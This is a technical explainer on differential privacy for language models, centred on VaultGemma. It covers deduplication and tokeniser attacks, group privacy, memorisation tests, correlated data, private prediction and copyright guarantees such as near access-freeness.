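Repeating the test token by token recovers whole documents. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter. The attack started from the standard opening line of a key file and recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. DP-SGD could not have helped, because the models had never trained on the keys and their weights contained nothing about them. The researchers also tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a similar filter, and inferred that its training data probably ended in October 2021.

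Less obviously, a developer can break the condition by using the private text to choose between private results. Releasing every checkpoint is safe, and so is choosing one by its score on a public benchmark, but choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error on the private text is a new computation on that text. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss the same problem with synthetic data, where a developer generates many texts from a private model and keeps those that most resemble the real ones.

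A program can privately measure how closely the synthetic texts resemble the real records. It sorts the synthetic texts into clusters, assigns each real record to the nearest cluster, and adds noise to the number of records in each. It then chooses texts from the clusters with the highest noisy counts. The survey recommends using most of the privacy budget for training. For a total of ε = 10, it suggests 9 for training and 1 for the counting.

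Google chose VaultGemma's training settings using many trial runs. For each combination of model size and noise level, its engineers trained seven models with different learning rates, which control the size of each update, and fitted a curve to the final losses to estimate the best rate. *VaultGemma* reports ε for the final run but no separate privacy loss from choosing the settings. If the trial runs used the private text, the settings carry some information about it. The leak is probably tiny because the settings are only a few numbers taken from fitted curves, but the formal guarantee does not cover it.

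The same applies to Google's memorisation test, because Google computed its published result from private text. It would be hard to learn anything about one person from the published result.

### Preparing the data

Post-processing concerns steps after the private computation. Steps before it, such as cleaning the data, are riskier because one person's record can affect how a program processes everyone else's. DP-SGD protects each record in the prepared dataset, but removing one record from the original data may change many prepared records.

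Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated items, shows how serious this can be. Debenedetti and colleagues picked a target image from a standard collection and made 256 altered versions of it. Each version counted as a duplicate of the target but not of the other versions, so the program deleted them only if the target was in the dataset. As a result, two datasets that differed in one image before deduplication differed in 256 afterwards.

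The researchers then trained 128 models with DP-SGD and attacked them. When the stated ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, the real ε for the whole procedure was at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. DP-SGD worked correctly in each case, but the stated ε applied to the deduplicated data rather than the data the developer had collected.

This attack requires planting items in the training data, which is possible with web text but takes effort. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated text is a much greater danger in practice. A developer who follows that advice should not present the ε from DP-SGD as a guarantee for the original collection.

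A filter that examines one document at a time avoids this problem. For example, if a rule deletes anything resembling a phone number, adding or removing Alice's document does not affect what happens to Bob's. *VaultGemma* describes filters for unsafe text, certain personal information and material from public test sets, most of which could work one document at a time. The problem arises in steps that compare private documents with each other, including some packing programs that put similar documents into the same sequence.

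*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) discusses several remedies. A developer can base the preparation only on public data, if good public data exists, or make the preparation differentially private, which adds complexity and sometimes costs more than the private training. The paper proposes leaving the preparation as it is and calculating how much it adds to ε.

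The calculation depends on how many other records one record can affect and how much it can change each one. Suppose 10,000 people give their age, another 10,000 leave it blank, and a program fills each blank with the average. Changing one person's age from 0 to 100 changes 10,000 other records, but only by 0.01 years each. These changes total 100 years, the same as the change to that person's own record. The extra privacy loss is therefore modest for algorithms that respond smoothly to changes in their input, whereas a calculation that only counted the changed records would give a useless guarantee.

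This approach is poorly suited to language models. Hu and colleagues' results for gradient-based training assume known limits on how sharply the loss can change, which are hard to establish for a large neural network. In addition, deduplication removes whole records instead of shifting them slightly.

### The tokeniser

A language model's tokeniser is usually also built from data. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. An unusual string therefore becomes a token only if it appears often enough in the tokeniser's training text. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes the Reddit usernames "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan".

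*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced methods for inferring from a tokeniser whether a dataset was in its training text. The study also found that commercial tokenisers from OpenAI and DeepSeek contain tokens that could support such attacks. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) improved on these attacks in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. They trained 8 to 20 tokenisers on random halves of a collection of 4,133 websites to learn which tokens were rare. Then they measured how much of a website's text the target tokeniser covered with rare tokens. If a site often uses an unusual string that is in the vocabulary, the string may well be there because the site was in the training text.

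The attack's AUC was 0.875 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 0.750 for one of 80,000, where 0.5 is random guessing. The larger vocabulary has room for rarer strings. At the larger size, deleting tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text reduced the AUC only to 0.761 once the attacker had adapted. Deleting about 115,000 tokens reduced it to 0.591. Limiting how much each website could contribute left the AUC at 0.725.

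The attack identifies whole websites, which is much easier than identifying one page. It also has limited relevance to VaultGemma, because Jain and colleagues did not test SentencePiece, the tool that produced VaultGemma's 256,000-token vocabulary. Google built that vocabulary without differential privacy and also uses it for its Gemini models. The tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so no phone number or account number can be a token, but an unusual name or username could be a token if it occurred often enough.

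Google defines VaultGemma's record as a sequence after packing, so the guarantee compares two lists of packed sequences that differ in one sequence and use the same tokeniser. It limits what the weights reveal about a sequence but does not cover what the vocabulary reveals. This gap hardly matters for a string that occurs in only one sequence, because a single occurrence almost never gets a string into the vocabulary. It matters more for a community whose slang or usernames recur across many pages.

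A developer could close the gap by building the tokeniser privately. However, *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) explains that this requires a large privacy budget of its own, because a tokeniser needs counts for an enormous number of possible strings. Post-processing needs a smaller budget. The developer can train a first model privately with a tokeniser built from public text, have it generate a large sample, and build the new tokeniser from that sample. Generating the sample and building the tokeniser add nothing to the first model's ε, although training a final model on the private data with the new tokeniser would add to the total.

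### Text in a prompt

Private training does not protect what users type into a model. If someone pastes a medical letter into a chatbot, the letter was never in the training data, and in the post-processing proof it is part of f, the function applied to the trained weights. The model can repeat the letter in full in its reply. Whether anyone else sees it depends on how the provider stores and uses conversations.

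Some security systems expose prompts to other users. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that keeps a record of every image submitted by any user and rejects new ones that look too similar, since attackers often send many slight variations of one image. An attacker could learn whether somebody had already submitted a particular image by submitting it too and seeing whether the system rejected it. In a test with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, the attack was right every time.

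If a provider later trains a model on saved conversations, those conversations become records in a new dataset, and the provider has to choose a privacy unit and an ε for them.

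## Group privacy and repeated text

The limits calculated so far for VaultGemma's output assume that a secret string occurs in only one training record, but the same phone number may appear on a dozen web pages. Group privacy extends the guarantee to datasets that differ in k records instead of one, and the guarantee weakens as k grows.

### Changing one record at a time

Suppose D and D* differ in k records. We can turn one into the other by changing a single record at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D = D₀, D₁, …, D_k = D*. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next, so the definition of differential privacy applies at every step. The earlier conversion from add-or-remove to replace-one adjacency was a chain of two steps, which gives

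Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + e^ε × δ + δ

After k steps, the result is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D*) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ

The sum in brackets has k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε), so an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism is (kε, k e^((k−1)ε) δ)-differentially private for groups of k records. Dwork and Roth give the bound in this form. The group's ε grows linearly with k, but its δ grows exponentially because each step in the chain multiplies the δ of every later step by e^ε.

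If a survey has ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the guarantee for a family of four is ε = 2. An observer who starts out 50% sure can become at most 62% sure that one member took part, but up to 88% sure that the whole family did.

Privacy loss over many training steps grows roughly with the square root of their number, but Dwork and Roth point out that groups get no similar saving as their size increases, even when δ is zero. Each training step draws fresh noise, so losses partly cancel, whereas the same noise protects every member of a group. For example, suppose a count of people with some trait is published with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. If k people with the trait join the dataset, the true count rises by k, and any published value above the new count is exactly e^(kε) times as likely as it was without them. With the group present, half of all published values fall in that range.

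### How a private model learns anything

A guarantee that protected large groups as strongly as individuals would make the data useless. Dwork and Roth give the example of replacing every cancer patient in a survey with a healthy teenager. The share of respondents who regularly run three miles should change a lot, and a mechanism that hid the change would not report that share accurately.

When a mechanism adds noise to a count of people with some trait at ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10 and usually stays within 30 of zero. This hides whether any one person with the trait is in the data, but not whether a group of a thousand is.

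Language models learn in much the same way. Sequences that share a fact or a grammatical pattern push the weights in similar directions, so their clipped gradients add up while the noise partly cancels. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but it can generally supply one that many sequences contain. The number of sequences needed depends on the noise, which a later section covers.

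The theorem's bound depends on the number of records, not their content, so it equally allows a model to learn the capital of France or somebody's home address from 500 pages.

### Seven copies of one document

Google could sample the same document up to seven times for VaultGemma's training data, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate records. The table applies the general theorem to VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The last column gives the highest probability that the model writes a random ten-digit number in reply to a given prompt, if that number occurs in k records and nowhere else.

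| Records with the number (k) | ε for the group | δ for the group | Highest probability of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 12 | 24 | above 1 | no limit |

With seven copies, the limit is about one in 4,000, compared with one in 1.2 billion for a single copy. With 12 or more copies, the theorem gives no useful limit. For most of its sources, Google sampled each document fewer than three times, so the second row is more typical than the fourth. But these repeats add to any repetition already on the web. A notice posted on four websites could appear in 28 records if Google sampled every copy seven times.

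These numbers are upper bounds on leakage, not estimates of it. They apply to any mechanism with this ε and δ, including mechanisms designed to leak as much as those parameters allow.

### Tighter bounds for DP-SGD

A bound that uses the details of DP-SGD can be much lower. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) starts from the number of group members that enter each batch. With Poisson sampling, this number follows a binomial distribution, because each of the k members enters independently with the same small probability. Clipping limits each member's gradient to length C, so j members can shift the noisy sum by at most j × C. In the worst case, the attacker has to distinguish Gaussian noise centred at 0 from Gaussian noise whose centre moves by 0, C, 2C and so on, with binomial probabilities. A privacy accountant can compute the loss for one step exactly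 and combine the losses across steps.

Ganesh tested this on a standard image-classification set-up, with 2,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data and δ = 10⁻⁶. The group's ε stayed close to proportional to the group size k, even when ε reached about 50, while the ε from the general conversion grew exponentially. To cover a large group, the general conversion also needs a one-record guarantee at an extremely small δ, which led the TensorFlow Privacy library to return an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records at a noise multiplier of 1.

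*VaultGemma* gives no figure for groups, but its settings suit this method well. A given sequence enters about one batch in 24,500. The chance that two of seven copies share a batch at any point in the run is about 0.35%, so the copies act mostly like one sequence sampled seven times as often. A rough calculation with Ganesh's theorem gives seven copies an ε of around 7 with δ still at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the general theorem gives ε = 14 with a δ a million times larger. That would lower the limit for the ten-digit number from one in 4,000 to something like one in ten million.

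Even the tighter bound is for the extreme case in which all the copies' gradients point in the same direction and have the maximum length.

### Two memorisation tests with different results

Google's memorisation test, described earlier, drew its million passages evenly from VaultGemma's training sources and compared 50-token continuations. It found no exact matches and no near matches, which could differ in up to 10% of the tokens. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, reproduced some passages. The rate was about 0.04% for Gemma 2 2B, which has two billion parameters.

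Diwan and colleagues chose passages that a model is likely to have memorised. They started with 15,000 passages from a public benchmark, all drawn from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection that many developers have used for training. According to their paper, each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and its second half isn't a trivial repetition. After they converted the text to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. They used the same prompt and continuation lengths as Google.

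| Model | Exact matches | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma's rate of exact matches was about 30% below that of Gemma 2 2B, which used a similar training recipe. Some of that difference may come from size, since larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B, which has about as many parameters as VaultGemma but a different recipe, had nearly the same rate as Gemma 2 2B. When Diwan and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept the best, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. Asking for 75 tokens instead of 50 reduced VaultGemma's rate to 4.3%.

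The two results are compatible because the tests sampled different kinds of text. Most passages in a random sample of a web-scale collection probably occur once or a few times, and the guarantee is strong for those. The benchmark consists of repeated passages, for which the guarantee is weak.

The group bound also gives a rough idea of how many training records contained the passages VaultGemma reproduced. If every benchmark passage was in exactly five of Google's records and could not be predicted from other text, the general theorem would allow fewer than 0.03 exact matches on average among the 14,460 passages. With seven records each, it would allow about two. The test found about 1,100, which the bound allows only if each passage is in at least about ten records. So if Google implemented DP-SGD correctly, the reproduced passages were either in many more than five records or predictable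 from similar text.

Both are plausible. Google's training data is many times larger than the Pile, and its sampling repeated some documents. One passage VaultGemma completed was a block of comments that Apple's Xcode inserts into new iPhone app projects. Programmers have copied this block into a vast number of public code files.

There are further reasons for caution about the 7.6%. Nobody outside Google knows how often these passages occur in its training data, or whether all of them do. Even the count in the Pile is uncertain. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that each of 1,000 examples from the same benchmark occurs only once in the training set of GPT-Neo, a model trained on the Pile, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five. The benchmark also includes only passages that a language model had generated, so its rates are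 much higher than those for ordinary repeated text. Diwan and colleagues had no control group of similar passages from outside the training data, which would have shown how many completions were just good predictions.

The paper's second experiment looked for personal information and gave much weaker evidence than the first. It used six prompt templates, such as one that gives a first name and asks for a phone number, and ten common first names. In 2 of 200 queries, the completion contained details that matched a real person on the web. One of these completions named an employee of a London council and included a working email address and a phone number with the right country code.

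Diwan and colleagues say that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and with greedy decoding each prompt has only one answer. At least 140 of the 200 queries therefore repeated an earlier one, and the two hits could be the same answer counted twice. A model that has learned how an organisation forms its email addresses can also guess a real one by combining common names. VaultGemma may still hold personal information, but measuring how much would take a larger experiment with invented names as a control.

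### Deduplication

The obvious remedy is to remove the copies before training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied how repetition affects models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained without differential privacy. A 100-character sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in generated text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

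That increase is steep, but far less so than the worst case. Going from one copy to ten multiplies the factor in VaultGemma's general bound by about 66 million, from e² to e²⁰. The comparison is loose because Kandpal and colleagues averaged over different sequences, but it shows how far the theorem's bound can exceed ordinary behaviour.

Developers often remove duplicate web pages, but the remaining pages can still share paragraphs, quotations and advertisements. Kandpal and colleagues found millions of 400-character sequences that occurred ten or more times in each of two widely used web collections, and some occurred tens of thousands of times. They then compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on data from which other researchers had also removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. In a million samples from each, the model trained on that data reproduced about one-twentieth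 as many training sequences as the other.

The membership tests could identify some training sequences that occurred only once. Their average performance on these sequences was close to chance, but at a false positive rate of one per 1,000 sequences outside the training data, the best test identified 10% of them, compared with 60% of the training sequences that had many copies.

Deduplication therefore complements DP-SGD by reducing the number of copies, while DP-SGD limits what the model learns from each one. *VaultGemma* does not list deduplication among its data filters, although Google says it filtered the data to reduce the risk that the model recites sensitive text.

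The attack by Debenedetti and colleagues with 256 altered images, described earlier, showed that deduplication can break the formal guarantee for the original collection. How much it weakens the guarantee depends on the method. The safest method removes exact copies of whole records and keeps one of each. Adding or removing one original record then changes the deduplicated data by at most one entry, so the ε from DP-SGD still applies to the original data.

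Removing repeated passages inside documents is riskier. Suppose Alice's page shares a different paragraph with each of 50 other pages, and the program keeps only the first copy it finds, which is always Alice's. If she withdraws her page, each of the other 50 pages gets its paragraph back. Withdrawing one record from the original collection therefore changes 51 records in the cleaned one, and group privacy with k = 51 gives her no useful protection.

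### Near-duplicates and reworded facts

Deduplication can miss a copy with a few changed words, and that copy can still help the model memorise the original. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by inserting artificial sequences into a model's training data. With ten exact copies of a sequence, a membership test had an AUC of 0.90. With four tokens replaced at random in each copy, the AUC fell only to 0.87. When four or eight replacements were spread evenly through each copy, a program that removes any shared run of 50 tokens missed the copies, and the model still memorised much of the original. The paper calls this mosaic memory because the model assembles the sequence from overlapping fragments.

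Group privacy applies to inexact copies of a sequence just as it does to identical ones. To compare VaultGemma with a model that never saw the sequence in any form, we have to blank out every record that contains a version of it.

The same goes for a fact that appears in different words on many pages. Suppose 30 local news stories, forum posts and court summaries mention that a certain man was once bankrupt. No two share a sentence, so a deduplication program would not remove any of them. Removing the fact from the training data means changing 30 records, and the general theorem gives ε = 60, which is too large to be a useful limit. The tighter method would give a lower figure, but the gradients of all 30 pages could still push the model towards the same fact. A program would have to understand the text to find every page that implies the bankruptcy, and it would have to do the same for every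 fact about every person.

### Correlated records

In these examples, different records contain the same information. Records can also be correlated without repeating anything, as when members of a family catch the same disease. In 2011 the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy can give much less protection than people expect in such cases. More broadly, they claimed that no method can offer both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose.

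Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten people have it or none do. A hospital publishes the number of infected people in the area with ε = 0.5. The true count differs by ten between the two cases, so an observer who knows the rest of the data can go from 50% to 99.3% certainty that Bob is ill. If only Bob's record differed, the guarantee would limit the observer's certainty to 62%.

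Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. They used friendship data to infer people's locations from differentially private statistics about Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. They wrote that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, and proposed a stronger condition, dependent differential privacy, which requires more noise when records are correlated. To apply it, the data holder has to know how strongly the records depend on each other, and underestimating the dependence weakens the protection.

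Frank McSherry, a co-author of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, objected in the comments below their post. The definition's guarantee holds whether or not records are correlated. McSherry distinguished between data from a person and data about a person, and differential privacy conceals only the former.

In the household example, if Bob withdraws his record, the other nine remain, and the observer can still reach 98.9% certainty. Bob's decision to take part hardly affects what the observer learns about him, as the definition guarantees.

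Mittal replied that removing your own genetic data may not keep it secret if a close relative is in the database, and that users might expect more protection than they get. McSherry agreed with the first point but questioned whether a person has the right to suppress a relative's data to protect their own.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement to a confusion between correlation and causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the survey through her own answer and through Byron's, because he inherited them. If a scientist could change Ada's genes before Byron was born, both answers might change, and the effect on the result could be as large as 2ε allows. If the scientist changed only Ada's answer, the effect would stay within ε. Differential privacy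 guarantees this ε limit without assuming that people's answers are independent. Limiting everything that the result reveals about Ada requires either that assumption or an observer who already knows all the other answers.

The same question arose in a dispute about the US census. In 2021 a team of researchers used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, answered that calling this a privacy breach would "define science to be a privacy attack", because the predictions rest on a relationship between names, places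 and ethnicity across the population. The prediction for a voter can change if they move across the country, even though their ethnicity stays the same.

This reply is convincing for population-level patterns, and it shows that correlated records do not refute the theorem. It is less convincing for a language model trained on web pages. A home address that 40 pages copy from one another is a detail about one individual, and it does not follow from any pattern in the population. The choice to take part also means little here, because the person may have written none of those pages and may not know that they exist. The sequence-level guarantee still holds, since no single page makes much difference to what the model reveals, but the person has no record of their own to withdraw.

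## Guarantees on the generated text alone

The guarantees so far cover a model's weights, which is more than many providers need. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers shows users only text, so it could apply differential privacy to the answers and leave the weights unprotected. Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman formalised this approach in 2018 as private prediction. The mechanism takes a dataset D and a prompt x and returns an answer y. For all neighbouring datasets, every prompt and every answer, it must satisfy

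Pr[M(D, x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′, x) = y]

If the guarantee covers only the generated text, the provider can train its models without clipping gradients or adding noise, because only the outputs need randomness. But the weights have to stay secret, since the guarantee does not protect the training data from someone who copies them. Most methods also have to run many models, or many copies of one model, to produce each token.

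### Private prediction step by step

Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, build on a typical method, which produces synthetic versions of private texts. In outline, private prediction for text works like this:

1. Split the private data into N parts, so that each record is in only one part.
2. Train a separate model on each part. Amin and colleagues skip the training and put each private text into the prompt of a separate copy of one public model.
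3. Give every model the text generated so far and collect its scores for the next token.
4. Shift and clip each model's scores so that they lie between −c and c, then average them across the models.
5. Turn the averages into probabilities at temperature τ and draw the next token at random.
6. Charge the token's privacy cost to the budget, append the token to the text and repeat.

The random draw in step 5 provides the privacy. One record influences one model, so it can move each average score by at most 2c/N. A token's probability is e^(score/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The numerator and the denominator can each change by a factor of at most e^(2c/(Nτ)), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(4c/(Nτ)). With N = 256 models, a temperature of τ = 1.5 and c = 10, ε = 4c/(Nτ) is about 0.10 per token. Adding this up over an answer of 100 tokens gives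 about 10.4. Tighter composition rules reduce that total, but it still grows with every token.

Adding more models lowers the privacy loss per token, but it leaves less data for each model, or takes more computation when the texts are in prompts.

### Why the budget runs out

Weights trained with differential privacy can be used to answer any number of queries without further privacy loss. In private prediction, the models behind the interface are not private, so generating each new token uses more of the privacy budget. Once the budget is gone, the provider has to stop answering or switch to a public model.

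Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured how the accuracy of PMixED changes with the number of tokens its privacy budget must cover. PMixED averages the predictions of models fine-tuned on separate parts of a private collection and moves them towards a public model's. They reimplemented it with GPT-2-small and about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, at a total ε of about 1. The public model alone predicted 24.4% of next tokens correctly, and the private models without any protection predicted 27.9%. PMixED reached 26.4% when the budget had to last for 100 tokens and 24.5% when it had to last for a million, where the public model answered 85% of the queries by itself.

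One way around the limit is to use the privacy budget only once. PATE, an early method for classifiers, uses noisy votes from an ensemble to label a fixed set of public examples, then trains a new model on those labels. The new model only post-processes the votes, so it can answer any number of queries without using more of the budget. A fixed collection of synthetic texts can be reused for the same reason.

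### Clustering and medians

Amin and colleagues generate such collections. Earlier methods grouped the private texts at random, which worked poorly when the texts covered different topics. For example, if one model is rewriting a restaurant review and another is rewriting a garage review, the average of their outputs fits neither review.

Their remedy is to group similar texts first. Finding the groups from the private texts would use privacy budget, and existing private clustering methods performed poorly. So they computed 1,000 cluster centres from public Wikipedia-derived text and assigned each private text to the nearest centre. They then counted the texts in each cluster with added noise, kept the 60 or 80 largest clusters and reassigned all the texts to those. Only the counting uses privacy budget, with ε = 0.1.

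Similar texts lead to similar scores, which makes the median a better choice than the average. Suppose 64 copies of the model score a token and nearly all the scores are close together. Removing one copy can move the median only as far as a neighbouring score, and not at all if the middle scores are identical. The privacy loss for a token therefore depends on the gaps between the scores around the median, and is small when those scores are close together. Because each private text belongs to only one batch, the total privacy loss is that of the batch with the largest loss, however many batches there are.

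The table gives results for a collection of news articles, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the generator. MAUVE measures how closely a generated collection resembles the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is the share of real articles that a classifier trained on the generated collection labels correctly.

| Training text for the classifier | ε | MAUVE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
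| Real articles | no guarantee | 0.872 | 93.8% |
| Earlier method, averaging | 10 | 0.156 | 70.4% |
| The same with a better model version and prompt | 10 | 0.633 | 85.1% |
| With clustering, averaging | 10 | 0.692 | 85.5% |
| With clustering, median | 2.5 | 0.713 | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the model version and the prompt. The fall in ε from 10 to 2.5 is also less than it seems, because only the 10 is a limit for any dataset and any output. Amin and colleagues calculated the 2.5 afterwards for these articles and this output, and another dataset could have given a higher value. The 2.5 also depends on the private texts, so publishing it could reveal a little about them.

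### Noise matched to disagreement

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also add noise only where models disagree, but they use a different definition of privacy. They form 128 overlapping subsets of the private collection, with every record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tune GPT-2-small separately on each. They choose one subset at random to be the real one, and the secret is which subset they chose.

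For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates, and each of the 128 models votes for one. The program adds noise to the real model's vote according to how much the votes differ, then releases the token with the highest resulting score. It adds no noise when the vote is unanimous, which happened at about 83% of positions when each model voted for its most likely token. It also tracks what an observer could have inferred about the secret so far and adjusts the noise to match.

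The definition, called PAC privacy (from "probably approximately correct"), limits the mutual information between the secret and the output, which measures how much the output tells an observer about the secret on average. An attacker who starts out 50% sure whether a record is in the real subset can be right with probability at most

1/2 + √(I/2)

where I is the total information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The budget here was 2⁻³² nats per token. After a million tokens I is about 0.00023, and the limit is 51.08%.

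The information still adds up token by token, but the loss of accuracy was small. The private system gave the correct next token 30.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% when sampling from a model fine-tuned on the whole collection and 25.6% when sampling from the public model. In a comparison at equal limits on membership inference, the private system kept 98% of its ensemble's advantage over the public model, whether it produced 100 tokens or a million. PMixED kept 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. The comparison used small ensembles, and PMixED might do better with a larger collection split among more models.

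Differential privacy is a stronger guarantee than PAC privacy. It holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas PAC privacy holds on average over an assumed distribution of secrets, in this case 128 equally likely subsets. The PAC privacy proof also assumes that the attacker already knows every private text and all 128 models and has only to identify the real subset, so the guarantee does not prevent the system from revealing the texts.

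Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani confirmed this in an experiment. They forced the 64 models whose subsets included a planted record to vote for its secret token. At a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, an attacker could not tell whether the record was in the real subset. But the system released the secret token about half the time, whether or not the record was in that subset, because the other models' votes had put the token among the options. At the tightest budgets the noise is thousands of times larger than a vote, so whenever the models disagree, the system picks almost at random from the tokens they voted for. This hardly hurts accuracy, because in 70% of disagreements no model had voted for the correct token.

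A hospital that wants to hide who its patients are could not use a system that might quote their letters. Differential privacy would protect the contents of the letters as well as the patients' identities, because it compares the output with what the system would have written without a given letter in its collection.

### Near access-freeness

Copyright protects only the expression in a work, such as its wording, and anyone may use its ideas. In the United States, a copyright holder who sues for copying generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two people who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright.

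Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the idea of access into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, choose a "safe" model that never trained on C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The number k is measured in bits, so each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. Summing the inequality over all outputs substantially similar to C shows that p is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce one of them.

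The safe model would normally have almost no chance of writing a long passage from a book it had never seen. For the 50-token passages described earlier, Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen text probabilities of at most about 10⁻²¹. With k = 20, the probability of copying such a passage would then be at most about 10⁻¹⁵. With k = 70, the bound would not limit copying, because 2⁷⁰ is more than 10²¹ and the bound would exceed 1.

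The inequality resembles the one in differential privacy but is weaker. It applies only to outputs, so the weights could contain the whole training set. It limits how much more likely an output can become but not how much less likely. Its probabilities come only from sampling the text, whereas those in private prediction also include the randomness of training. Vyas and colleagues think this weaker guarantee suits copyright. A chatbot that reveals somebody's diagnosis does the same harm whatever wording it uses, but a few bits of information about a novel are too little to infringe its copyright.

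### Combining two models

Any training method can be made near access-free without added noise. Suppose that each copyrighted work appears in only one training item. The developer splits the data into two halves and trains a model on each, q₁ and q₂. Whichever work we pick, at least one of these models never saw it and can serve as the safe model. The developer then combines them:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

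Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the minimums over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. An output is likely only if both models give it high probability. Since p is never more than q₁/Z or q₂/Z, the condition holds with k = log₂(1/Z) for that prompt. Z is 1 when the models have the same output distribution and 0 when they have no outputs in common.

For example, suppose that q₁ outputs a memorised passage half the time, q₂ outputs a different memorised passage half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Taking the minimum removes both passages. The remaining probabilities add up to 1/2, so k is 1 bit.

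If up to m items contain the same work, the developer needs m + 1 parts, so duplicates soon make the method expensive.

Vyas and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of language models, one with 125 million parameters per model and the other with 350 million, combining each pair token by token. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. For the larger pair, the average k per token was 7% of the entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about the next token. This average is a poor guide to the dangerous cases, because k is largest where the two models' predictions differ most, as on a passage that only one of them has memorised.

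They also tested a variant on an image generator. The variant draws an image from a model trained on all the data and rejects it if that model assigns it a far higher probability than the safe models do. Two images stood in for copyrighted works and were repeated until they made up about 2% of the training data. The filter rejected 3.5% of images, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy.

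### Copying by a near access-free model

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still copy its training data word for word. One proof uses the two-model method. Suppose the training program builds an index that maps a description of each work's ideas to the work itself. Given a description, q₁ looks up the work and outputs it with certainty. q₂, which was not trained on the work, gives it a probability of perhaps 10⁻²¹.

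The minimum is zero for every output except the work, where it is 10⁻²¹. Dividing by Z, which is also 10⁻²¹, gives the work a probability of 1. The combined model therefore outputs the work in reply to a prompt that contains none of the work's wording. The theorem by Vyas and colleagues still holds, because k for this prompt is about 70 bits, but the user cannot tell from the prompt or the reply that k is so large.

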